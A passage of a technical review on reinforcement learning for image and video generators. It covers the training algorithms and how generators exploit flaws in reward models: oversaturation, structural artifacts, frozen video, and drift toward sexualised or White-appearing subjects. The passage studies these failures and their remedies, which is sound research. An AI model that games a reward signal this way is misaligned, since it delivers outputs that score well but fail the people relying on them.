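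However, most of this evidence is about accuracy, and an accurate reward model can still be easy to hack. Wu and colleagues' 4B reward model was less accurate than their 2B model on held-out pairs from its own dataset (65.4% versus 69.4%), but Seedream got a higher prompt-alignment rating after training against the 4B model (79.5 versus 75.3). Accuracy on pairs from other datasets predicted this result better. The Z-Reward student's 88.6% comes from Jin and colleagues' own test set, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual images that a generator may produce late in training.

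On such images the student could do worse than its teacher. It learned to match the teacher's scores on the images used for distillation, and may not match them elsewhere. A teacher that reasons might describe an unfamiliar fault in words and mark the image down, while the student has to detect it in one pass. Reasoning could also make the teacher's scores worse. If a generator finds images that lead the teacher to write a wrong description, the score may follow the description, as it did in Li and colleagues' 32B model. Training the same generator separately against each model would show which effect is stronger, but Jin and colleagues trained theirs only against the student.

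### A gradient for the generator to follow

The student's expected score varies smoothly with the pixels, so Jin and colleagues could send the score's gradient back through the generator. A VLM can also provide a gradient without distillation. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) has a VLM answer, without written reasoning, whether a video matches its prompt, and sends the gradient of the answer's log-probability back through the last few generation steps.

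The worry is that the gradient may point to flaws in the reward model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the score along one direction in image space is

r(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

where x is real quality and the sine term is a tiny error. The error never changes the score by more than 0.01, so it would hardly affect preference accuracy. But its slope reaches 10, while the slope of real quality is only 1. The gradient therefore mostly reflects the error. If one instead compares two images that are 0.1 apart, the error can change the measured slope by at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

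McAllister and colleagues use this kind of comparison. They generate two slightly different images and train the generator to move toward the one with the higher reward, partly because raw reward gradients can point toward effective ways of hacking. *ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make image generators faster, gives a similar reason for preferring policy-gradient methods. These methods use only the value of the reward and sample noisy outputs, which smooths out small errors. *ReDiF* adds that these methods can still lead to hacking.

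There is little experimental evidence that following the reward's gradient makes hacking easier. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to an earlier paper, which offered it as a hypothesis. It also notes that DRaFT, a method that follows the gradient, sometimes produced less varied images with patterns specific to the reward. *ReDiF* compares training with and without the reward's gradient, using the same reward, starting model and budget. But its gradient runs also removed the sampling noise and stopped the gradient before it reached the earliest steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of following the gradient.

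Generators also hack rewards whose gradients they never receive. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator trained with a policy-gradient method began adding people who didn't belong in the picture and drifting toward an animated style late in training. Extra constraints delayed hacking under both policy-gradient and gradient-following training. Human raters preferred the generator trained with Z-Reward to the original, so following the student's gradient doesn't necessarily ruin the images. Testing whether following the gradient makes hacking start sooner would require also training the same generator against the student with a policy-gradient method.

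## How does the score change the generator?

A reward model scores a finished image with one number, while the generator has billions of parameters and made the image in dozens of small steps. The training algorithm has to work out from that score how to change the parameters. Most current algorithms need only the score, so they work even with a reward model that writes a long rationale first. Others also need the score's gradient, and a written rationale blocks it.

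### Each denoising step as a decision

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to flow-matching generators. It treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt, the time t and a half-finished image, and its decision is the slightly cleaner image it produces next. The reward arrives only after the last step. As in other policy-gradient methods, training then makes the decisions that led to high-scoring images more likely and the others less likely.

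For this the algorithm needs to know how probable each decision was. Ordinary flow sampling is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same:

x_next = x + [v + (σ² / 2t) · (x + (1 − t) · v)] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is random noise and Δt is the time step, which is negative because generation runs from t = 1 to 0. The amount of noise is σ = a · √(t / (1 − t)), with a = 0.7 in the experiments. The expression x + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, so the correction removes a little extra old noise to offset the new noise.

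Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 at t = 0.5 and the network predicts a velocity of −1.2. With ten equal steps, deterministic sampling would move it to 0.32. The noisy version instead draws the new value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and might get 0.45. Training then moves the mean toward 0.45 if the finished image scores well, and away from it if the image scores badly.

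"Well" and "badly" are relative to other images for the same prompt. For a group of images with rewards r, image i gets the group-relative advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Comparing within a group matters because prompts differ in difficulty. If "a cat" usually earns 0.9 and "five cats juggling" earns 0.3, a comparison across prompts would reinforce mediocre pictures of single cats. The generator then maximises

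J = average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A) − λ · KL

where ρ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that made the image. It starts at 1. Once ρ exceeds 1 + c for a good image, raising it further gains nothing, so one batch of images can't pull the generator very far. The KL term penalises drift from the starting model.

Every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, whether it helped or hurt the result. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes this credit-assignment problem as severe for visual tasks.

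Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published almost the same method in the same month, in *DanceGRPO*. They found that the first 30% of steps, when the image is mostly noise, contribute the most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all steps. They settled on a random 60% of the steps. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the group-relative recipe as the generic one for this kind of training.

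Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check counts, colours and positions. It also raised the model's accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. Fixed rules supplied the reward in both cases.

Generating images takes up much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and kept 40 for normal use. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images have shifted colours and blurred details, but the algorithm only needs scores that show which images are better than the rest of their group. The reward model also scores rougher images than users will see. A model that grades on an absolute scale might mark them all down for blur, leaving little of the scale to distinguish them by other qualities.

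The reward can also be very coarse. Xue and colleagues replaced a continuous score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the generator still learned. A reward model that writes a paragraph and ends with "pass" or "fail" would therefore be usable, though the generator learns nothing from a group in which every image passes.

### Learning from good and bad images without step probabilities

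*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids step probabilities by applying the pre-training method to the generator's own finished images. The reward determines whether training moves the generator's prediction toward each image or away from it.

The method first converts the raw reward into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((raw reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

Z is a scaling factor. The loss then has a positive and a negative part:

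L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new

Here v is the correct velocity for the image, v_old is the prediction of the generator that made it, and v_new is the prediction in training. v⁻ is the mirror image of v⁺ on the other side of v_old. For a single image, the loss is lowest at

v_new = v_old + (2r − 1) · (v − v_old) / β

With β = 1, an image with r = 1 pulls the prediction all the way to that image's velocity, one with r = 0.5 has no effect, and one with r = 0 pushes the prediction equally far in the opposite direction. The effect scales with 2r − 1, which is the clipped advantage, so DiffusionNFT uses the score in much the same way as Flow-GRPO. In practice, the network averages over many images and moves gradually.

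Because DiffusionNFT's loss needs only finished images and their rewards, developers can use any sampler. Zheng and colleagues got better results with deterministic samplers than with noisy ones, especially when PickScore was the reward, because PickScore is sensitive to leftover noise. In direct comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000.

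Without the negative part, rewards collapsed almost immediately. This doesn't happen with every method that learns only from good images. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the best image in each group, it kept improving, though it stayed well behind Flow-GRPO.

DiffusionNFT is also sensitive to how quickly the copy of the model that generates images is updated to match the copy being trained. Immediate updates make rewards rise fast but then make training unstable, while very slow updates keep training stable but make it take too long. Zheng and colleagues start with fast updates and slow them down later.

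*UniWorld-V2* uses DiffusionNFT for image editing. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of time.

### Sending the score's gradient through the sampler

ReFL, short for Reward Feedback Learning, is the method that Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward. It treats the reward model as one more layer on top of the generator. One round works like this:

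1. Start from noise and run the generator for most of its 40 steps, without storing what a gradient would need.
2. At a randomly chosen step between the 30th and the 40th, run the network once more with gradients switched on.
3. Predict the finished image directly from that point, and score it.
4. Send the gradient of the score back through the reward model and that single step, and update the generator.

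Xu and colleagues chose the range after looking at how ImageReward scored unfinished images. In the first 15 steps, all the scores were low. After about 30 steps, the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones. Always using the last step made training very unstable, so they picked a random step from the range.

Each image now provides far more information, because the gradient indicates how every pixel should change rather than whether the whole image was above average. But the gradient doesn't reach the early steps, which determine the layout. Zheng and colleagues explain that passing it back through a long chain of steps takes too much memory and can make it explode.

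Where a gradient is available, ReFL holds up well. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 against HPS-v2.1, a CLIP-based scorer, and the score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO and 0.357 with ReFL. The practical advantage of DanceGRPO is that it puts no conditions on the reward model:

| Algorithm | What it needs from the reward model | Can the reward model write a rationale first? |
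|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | A number for each finished image | Yes |
| DiffusionNFT | A number for each finished image | Yes |
| ReFL | A score and its gradient with respect to the image | Not if the gradient has to pass through the text |

ReFL works with CLIP scorers, with regression heads and with expected scores read without reasoning, such as those of the Z-Reward student.

### When the images in a group are nearly equal

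As with the expected scores of 4.01 and 3.99, dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn scoring noise into full-sized advantages. Suppose four images get rewards of 0.96, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96. The mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are

0, −1.41, +1.41, 0

Four images with rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 get exactly the same advantages, although their standard deviation, 0.071, is ten times as large.

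Purely random noise slows training but doesn't push the generator in a consistent direction, because the errors cancel over many groups. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If a reward model gives slightly darker images an extra 0.01, the darkest of four otherwise equal images will keep getting the large positive advantage, and the generator will drift toward dark pictures. This becomes more likely as training goes on, because once the generator reliably produces good images for a prompt, the images in each group differ little in quality.

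The filter in *UniWorld-V2* discards a group if its mean reward is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. It would discard the first group above and keep the second. But it would also keep a group with rewards of 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50, because the mean is below 0.9, and that group's noise gets amplified just as much.

Filtering raised the score of Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, on GEdit-Bench only from 7.74 to 7.76. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one had raised it from 7.66 to 7.74. The gain from filtering may be small because DiffusionNFT doesn't have to divide by the group's own standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the standard deviation of all rewards as the divisor Z, and *UniWorld-V2* gives the same example. If Z is 0.1, the image with a reward of 0.97 gets a factor 2r − 1 of only 0.1, while the image with a reward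 of 0.6 in the other group gets the full 1. A filter would then have little amplification left to remove.

### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification, which they call "illusory advantage", for much of the reward hacking in GRPO training. Instead of scoring each image alone, they compare every pair in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward:

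w_i = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. The comparisons come from UnifiedReward-Think, the reasoning reward model that many of the same researchers had built.

The mathematical argument for win rates is that the training gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, so tightly clustered scores produce oversized updates, while win rates spread out between 0 and 1. This argument is incomplete because the differences from the mean shrink along with σ, so normalised advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, whatever the rewards were. For example, converting the rewards 0.96, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96 into win rates gives 1/3, 0, 1 and 1/3, and the advantages become −0.23, −1.15, +1.61 and −0.23. The third image, which led by only 0.01, gets a slightly larger advantage than it would from the raw rewards.

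Win rates can still help by limiting the influence of a single extreme score. More importantly, a reward model that compares two similar images side by side may detect a real difference that it would miss when scoring each alone. In that case, the advantages reflect quality more than noise.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt and compared the results on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets the prompt's requirements, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of 400 such checks.

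| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think comparisons | 69.46 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

The fourth row is a useful control because it uses the same reward model as the third and differs only in how training uses the scores. Wang and colleagues report that this change alone greatly reduced a drift toward unnaturally dark images, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. On the benchmark, though, it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points between the third row and the last. The other 5.1 points came with the switch from UnifiedReward to UnifiedReward-Think. The two models differ in more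 than reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

The evidence that win rates reduce hacking comes mostly from example images. In these, training on HPSv2 scores oversaturates the colours and training on UnifiedReward scores darkens the images, while Pref-GRPO does neither. PickScore and the aesthetic score don't reveal these flaws, since both also rise for the generators that have them. A blind comparison by human raters of images from late in training would have been more convincing.

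Win rates were also robust to some errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals mostly cancel out, so this doesn't test a reward model that consistently prefers the wrong thing. The images such a model favors would win most of their comparisons.

The extra computing time is moderate for small groups. With 8 images per prompt, computing the reward took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for individual scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

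### Limiting how far the generator drifts

A more general precaution is to penalise the generator for moving away from its starting point. In Flow-GRPO this is cheap to compute. Each step of both the current and the original generator is a normal distribution with the same spread, so the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their means:

KL = ‖mean_new − mean_start‖² / (2σ² · |Δt|)

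For the pixel in the earlier example, moving the mean from 0.34 to 0.40 adds a penalty of 0.0036 / 0.098, or about 0.04. Moving it twice as far quadruples the penalty. The generator can still make small changes with almost no penalty, but a large change has to increase the reward enough to offset a large one.

Liu and colleagues trained the same generator with and without the penalty. They tracked image quality with DeQA, an automatic score for blur, distortion and similar faults, which stood at 4.07 before training:

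| Reward | Score before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty | DeQA, no penalty | DeQA, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The penalty barely reduced the reward and prevented most of the damage to image quality. This makes sense for GenEval and text accuracy, because those rewards don't measure how an image looks and only the penalty preserved its appearance. With PickScore, image quality held up with or without the penalty, but without it the images lost variety, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

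Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. This may be compatible with the Flow-GRPO experiments, where the trained score also barely changed and the harm appeared only in things the reward didn't cover. Xue and colleagues also note that, after training, their generator tends to make similar images from different starting noise. The penalty had prevented this loss of variety in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

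In ReFL, Xu and colleagues limit the generator's drift by alternating reward updates with ordinary pre-training updates on captioned images. This keeps the generator close to real data rather than to its own earlier behaviour.

Early stopping is the simplest option. The developer saves copies of the generator during training and keeps one from before the images got worse. The reward can't be used to decide when to stop. In Pref-GRPO's run with HPSv2 as the reward, image quality collapsed at around step 160 while the score kept rising. Someone therefore has to look at the images or track a measure other than the reward.

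Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, because a penalised run can keep image quality intact and still eventually reach the same reward as an unpenalised run. Stopping an unpenalised run early loses whatever reward it would have gained later. Their evidence is a set of training curves, which also show that the penalised runs take longer.

Neither safeguard corrects the reward model. A drift penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and the generator can still gain by following a strong enough bias in the reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hacking occasionally occurred for certain prompts despite the penalty.

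### What changes for video

The algorithms stay the same for video, but each clip takes many times more computation than an image. Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 GPUs (Nvidia data-centre chips) to train a text-to-video generator on small clips of 480 × 480 pixels, compared with 32 for flow-matching image generators and 8 for Stable Diffusion. Those figures are from May 2025, so the absolute requirements have probably changed since, but the large gap between video and images remains.

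The reward model also has more to process. Xue and colleagues list 32 prompts per iteration and 12 samples per prompt, or 384 clips. If a VLM looks at 8 frames per clip and each frame takes about 500 tokens, scoring every clip takes about 1.5 million visual tokens, not counting the text it generates. Comparing every pair within each group would take 2,112 comparisons of two clips, or about 17 million visual tokens. Win rates are therefore much less practical for video.

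Sampling fewer frames reduces computation but can cause the reward model to miss brief faults. Suppose a clip has 24 frames per second and the reward model samples two per second, or every twelfth frame. A hand that has six fingers for only four frames will appear in the sample one time in three. At four frames per second, it will appear two times in three. Faults that fall between the sampled frames don't lower the generator's reward, and the reward becomes noisier when the same fault is sometimes sampled and sometimes missed. Xue and colleagues increased the number of frames per second that VideoAlign's reward model sampled to make training more stable.

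They had trouble finding a usable video reward. VideoScore, which preceded VideoScore2, gave unstable rewards, and VisionReward was inaccurate on individual qualities. They chose VideoAlign but dropped its score for how well a video matches the prompt because that was also unstable.

Starting noise also mattered more for video than for images. When clips for the same prompt began from different noise, Xue and colleagues saw reward hacking and unstable training, so they gave every clip in a group the same starting noise. They don't explain why this works. Shared noise probably gives the clips similar layouts, so the comparison depends on finer differences such as motion. But it should also make their scores cluster more tightly, and Wang and colleagues blame tightly clustered scores for hacking, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

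After training, the motion score of HunyuanVideo, Tencent's open video generator, rose from 1.37 to 3.85 and its visual score from 4.51 to 7.03. Scores from a model trained on preference pairs have no natural zero, so the percentage gains that Xue and colleagues report, 181% and 56%, mean little. Their human evaluation is better evidence. On 200 prompts, artists preferred the trained generator's clips to the original's.

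## How do generators hack scalar reward models?

Generators trained against scalar reward models tend to develop recognisable faults, such as garish colours, malformed objects or videos that barely move. Judging whether written reasoning prevents these faults requires knowing how severe they are without it and how much simpler remedies help. Some of the experiments below use object detectors or token probabilities, which aren't strictly scalar reward models, but they belong in the baseline because they don't write a rationale either.

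### One generator, four rewards

The most direct comparison comes from a team at UCLA, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They took Janus-Pro, an open generator that builds an image token by token instead of denoising it, and trained it separately on four rewards:

- HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences
- GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects
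- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, without reasoning
- HPS and GDino combined

The team tracked eight automatic scores during training. Training on a single reward mostly raised that reward's own score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Training on GDino or ORM raised object scores but lowered scores for aesthetics and technical quality. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which the team didn't train on, did not improve consistently under any reward.

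Training the generator with HPS led to vivid, oversaturated images. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All four rewards also led to structural artifacts, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

The artifacts were common to all because none of the rewards reliably measures whether objects are put together correctly. To check this, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, and recorded which got the higher score:

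| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy (tie = half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS does no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score gives the damaged image the higher score more often than chance would explain. GDino, ORM and UnifiedReward often give both images the same score, though they are right 74% to 78% of the time when the scores differ. A tie within a group gives the generator no signal, so training on these rewards does little to discourage artifacts.

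This also explains why combining rewards helped only in part. If the severity u of an artifact affects neither reward, then for any weights

∂(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/∂u = w₁ · 0 + w₂ · 0 = 0

Combining rewards helps when one penalises what the other encourages. GDino penalises missing objects, and the combined run improved more steadily than the single-reward runs. But GDino doesn't penalise strong colours, and the images stayed oversaturated.

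### A cheap detector for artifacts

The UCLA team's remedy is ArtifactReward, the last row of the table. It is an unmodified 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, that answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

r = p("no") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

The team improved the prompt rather than the VLM. A language model analysed the VLM's mistakes on about 200 labelled images and rewrote the prompt, and the team kept the versions that worked best. The final prompt mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours ArtifactReward, since the team tuned it for exactly this task.

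They then added it to each of the earlier rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the trained generator's images, for two sizes of Janus-Pro:

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
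| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Every reward made the small generator's images more realistic, despite the artifacts, but HPS and GDino alone made the larger generator's images less realistic than before training. HPS also lowered the larger generator's overall benchmark score from 0.469 to 0.451, which counts as hacking even under the strict definition.

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but usually lowered aesthetic scores, which fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small generator trained on HPS. Human ratings would make the evidence stronger, because GPT-4o may miss some of the same faults as Qwen2.5-VL. Still, ArtifactReward uses a VLM that writes nothing, so if a reasoning reward model also reduces artifacts, that may be because it is instructed to look for them rather than because it explains its answer.

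### Changes that nobody asked for

Some hacking leaves no visible flaw. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, at Princeton and Harvard, audited how reward models treat people of different genders and races. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise it starts from, by repeatedly following the gradient of the reward:

noise ← noise + η · ∇(K + λ · reward)

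Here η is the step size, K keeps the noise statistically normal, and λ is 1 to maximise the reward or −1 to minimise it.

Maximising PickScore undressed and sexualised the subjects of prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". The share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men.

To test for racial drift, the researchers used neutral prompts about occupations and started from noise that produced an Asian, Black or Latino person. After optimisation, an average of 89% of these people appeared White with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. As a control, the researchers maximised fine detail, a reward that involves no training data, and about 20% appeared White. PickScore produced little more drift than the control, at about 21%. When they minimised HPS instead, only about 25% appeared White, which is good evidence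 that the drift comes from the reward. They also scored sets of matched images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest".

These results show the direction in which the rewards push images, but not how far fine-tuning on those rewards would shift a generator's outputs. The method optimises one image at a time and needs the reward's gradient. The race labels come from a CLIP-based classifier, which will make some mistakes.

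Written reasoning might reduce the sexualisation, because an assessment could flag underwear that wasn't in the prompt. It is much less likely to stop the loss of diversity. A picture of a White doctor is a correct response to "a photo of a doctor", so assessing that picture alone would reveal no fault. The fault is that nearly all the doctors are White, and detecting it requires a measure of the whole set of images.

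### Videos that barely move

A video generator can avoid flicker, warped limbs and implausible physics by showing very little movement. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, notes that existing rewards tend to favour sharp, stable clips and so suppress motion.

The clearest case comes from Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*. They fine-tuned Wan2.1, an open video generator, on different mixtures of rewards and evaluated it on VBench, a standard video benchmark:

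| Rewards | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2 | 76.0 |
| VideoAlign | 2.8 | 71.0 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.6 | 80.4 |
| The same, plus a reward for movement | 75.0 | 84.1 |

Dynamic degree measures how much the clips move. In the third row, movement has nearly vanished while the overall score is well above its starting point, so a developer looking only at the overall score would have missed the problem. The reward in the last row uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames.

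In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that VideoAlign's motion-quality score tends to favor choppy or frozen videos over the originals. For each edited video, they made two copies that moved in coarser steps because they repeated frames, and one that was completely frozen. An altered copy received the highest motion-quality score in 98% of cases. The average score rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen clips. Human raters preferred the original to even the mildest alteration in 96% of votes.

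VideoReward's overall score ranked an altered copy first in 76% of cases, close to the 75% expected from random scores, since three of the four versions are altered. Its motion-quality score, however, is strongly biased. This makes the large rise in HunyuanVideo's motion score under DanceGRPO harder to interpret, although artists did prefer the trained generator's clips.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned UniVideo, a video-editing model, on a reward that combined prompt-following, faithfulness to the source and consistency between frames. Movement fell by 61% while the match to the prompt improved. The same reward increased movement by 19% in another generator, CogVideoX-2b, so a bias in the reward doesn't always lead to the same failure.

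Rewards made for still images carry a similar risk. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames, instead of only the last one, lowered a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. ImageReward scores each frame separately, so motion can't raise the score.

### Could reasoning remove the causes?

Reward models fail to penalize lost motion partly because they have trouble detecting it. Li and colleagues tested whether the internal features of their own reward model, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, distinguished original clips from altered ones. A simple classifier using those features could tell originals from frozen clips 96% of the time, but from mildly altered clips only 53% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. A more complex classifier might have done better, but if the model doesn't encode the difference, its rationale can't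 describe it. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that they asked for quality ratings, also marked down frozen clips but scored originals and mildly altered ones about the same.

To fix this, they gave the reward model the differences between consecutive frames as an extra input and trained it on altered clips. It then ranked the original first every time, and when they fine-tuned UniVideo against it, movement stayed within 1% of its starting level. With the same training but without the extra input, the reward model performed at chance on the mildest alteration. Reasoning could help here if the judge can request more frames, as VR-Thinker does, but then the benefit comes from the extra frames.

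Reasoning may help more with surface features that correlate with human preference. People often prefer colourful pictures, so a scalar model may learn that more saturation is always better. A rationale that grades composition, realism and prompt-following separately gives the model more to learn from, but this works only if the rationales are better than the labels. PARROT's teacher explains choices that people have already made. If annotators chose an oversaturated image, the teacher may well generate a rationale that counts the "vibrant colours" as a strength, which would pass the bias on to the student.

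A reward model trained on limited data is unprepared for what a generator produces late in training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen et al., 2025) reports that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality reference images. During training, a generator's average score can rise above that of the reference images even when its own images are worse. A VLM has been trained on far more kinds of images than any preference dataset contains, and writing an assessment may help it apply that knowledge to unfamiliar faults. But ArtifactReward uses the same knowledge and gives only a one-word answer, so the advantage may come from the VLM rather than from the written assessment.

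### Spikes and unreachable targets

Other causes lie in how the scores are learned and used during training, and adding a rationale would not fix them. In *SoliReward*, a project with Tencent's video team, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) blame *reward spikes*. Bradley-Terry training pushes the scores of good videos above those of bad ones but doesn't limit how far apart the scores of two good videos can be. The reward model can therefore give a few good videos extreme scores because of some shortcut feature, and the generator learns to reproduce that feature.

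Group-relative training magnifies the effect of a spike in the reward. If seven clips in a group score 1 and the eighth scores 3, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the best clip gets only +1.53.

Lian and colleagues had annotators mark each video as pass or fail, which produced more consistent labels than comparisons did (77% agreement versus 55%). They paired passing videos with failing ones, even from different prompts, and also paired passing videos with each other as ties. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

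L = −μ log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ) log σ(−Δ)

where μ is 1 if the first video should win and 0.5 for a tie. For a tie, the loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2, so training pulls the scores of good videos together. They don't treat two failing videos as a tie because one may be much worse than the other.

The ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. But training raised HunyuanVideo's score for realistic human bodies from 0.843 to 0.900 with ties, and only to 0.869 without them. In another test, adding a pass-or-fail classification loss barely changed accuracy but lowered the body score to 0.883. This is good evidence that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can train a generator differently. It is weaker evidence that hacking fell overall, because a person who hardly moves also has fewer chances to look deformed. The other measure,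 VideoAlign's motion quality, wouldn't reveal a loss of movement either.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, point to differences between prompts. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, yet many methods use one target C for all of them:

L = C − Σ w_k R_k

where R_k are the rewards and w_k their weights. They argue that this drives the generator to exploit shortcuts on prompts where C is out of reach. In this formula, however, C is a constant and disappears from the gradient, so it can't affect training at all. The argument works better for a loss such as (C − R)², which pushes harder the further the score is from the target.

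*CoRe* (2026) documents such a case, training a video generator toward a reward of 0.9 with a reward model that gives both real and generated videos about 0.55. The generator never reaches the target, so the loss keeps pushing it toward higher scores, and its dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9. When the objective was a relative gap between scores instead, the dynamic degree was 69.4.

Ba and colleagues also suspect that less accurate reward models are easier to hack. In their tests, CLIP similarity predicted human choices 60% of the time, while a preference score had 88% accuracy. When they trained on CLIP similarity alone, it rose by 7.3% and the preference score fell by 4.4%. This is the only cause in this group that reasoning could reduce, if it makes the scores more accurate.

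### Remedies that need no rationale

A reasoning reward model is worth its extra computation only if it works better than cheaper remedies. Mao and colleagues keep updating the reward model during training. They collect good reference images, and whenever the generator's average PickScore rises above that of the references, they retrain PickScore to tell the two apart:

L = −log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

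A shortcut that inflates the score then becomes a sign that an image is generated, so the reward for it falls. Stable Diffusion 3 trained this way reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO, and expert raters preferred its images for quality in 70% of comparisons. But PickScore's bias didn't disappear, and image quality was still somewhat worse than before this training.

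They got better results by replacing PickScore with DINO, a vision network not trained on preference labels, and training a small classifier on top of it to recognise the reference images. Raters preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics 72% of the time, and quality and fit to the prompt improved too. The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so some of the gain comes from imitating it. Imitation doesn't explain all of it, though, because raters also preferred this method to direct fine-tuning on the reference images in over 70% of comparisons.

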